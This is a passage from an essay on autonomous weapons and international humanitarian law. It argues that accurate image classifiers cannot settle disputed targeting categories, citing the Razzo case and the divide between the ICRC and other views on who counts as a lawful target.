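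The Razzo case supports her point. The coalition correctly identified men and a gate in clear drone footage. Its error was to classify men opening a gate as "access control", a category that already assumed an enemy headquarters. A recogniser trained on images with that label could have been accurate and well calibrated against its labels and still have identified the same homes as targets.

Lawyers also disagree about the categories themselves. Schmitt and Schauss, along with many states, consider any member of an organised armed group a lawful target at any time. The Red Cross accepts this only for members with a continuous combat function. Suppose software assigns a 95% probability that a man belongs to such a group, 40% of its members have a combat function, and nothing in the image shows which ones. The probability that he is a lawful target is 95% on the first view and 38% on the second,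 and better recognition would not close that gap.

A defender of the competence condition could answer that some categories are much less open to dispute than others. Hardly anyone disputes that an enemy tank in battle is a military objective. Restricting targets to such objects, as the Red Cross wants, would avoid many of the cases Suchman has in mind, but it would not settle whether a tank's crew is surrendering or a farmer is towing the tank away.

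Her criticism also shows that competence requires more than a reliable classifier. An agent about to kill should be able to notice when a category does not fit the person or object in front of it, or when reasonable people dispute the category. A novelty detector cannot notice such a dispute, because the images contain no evidence of it. Only the people who choose the labels and decide where to send the weapon can meet that part of the condition.
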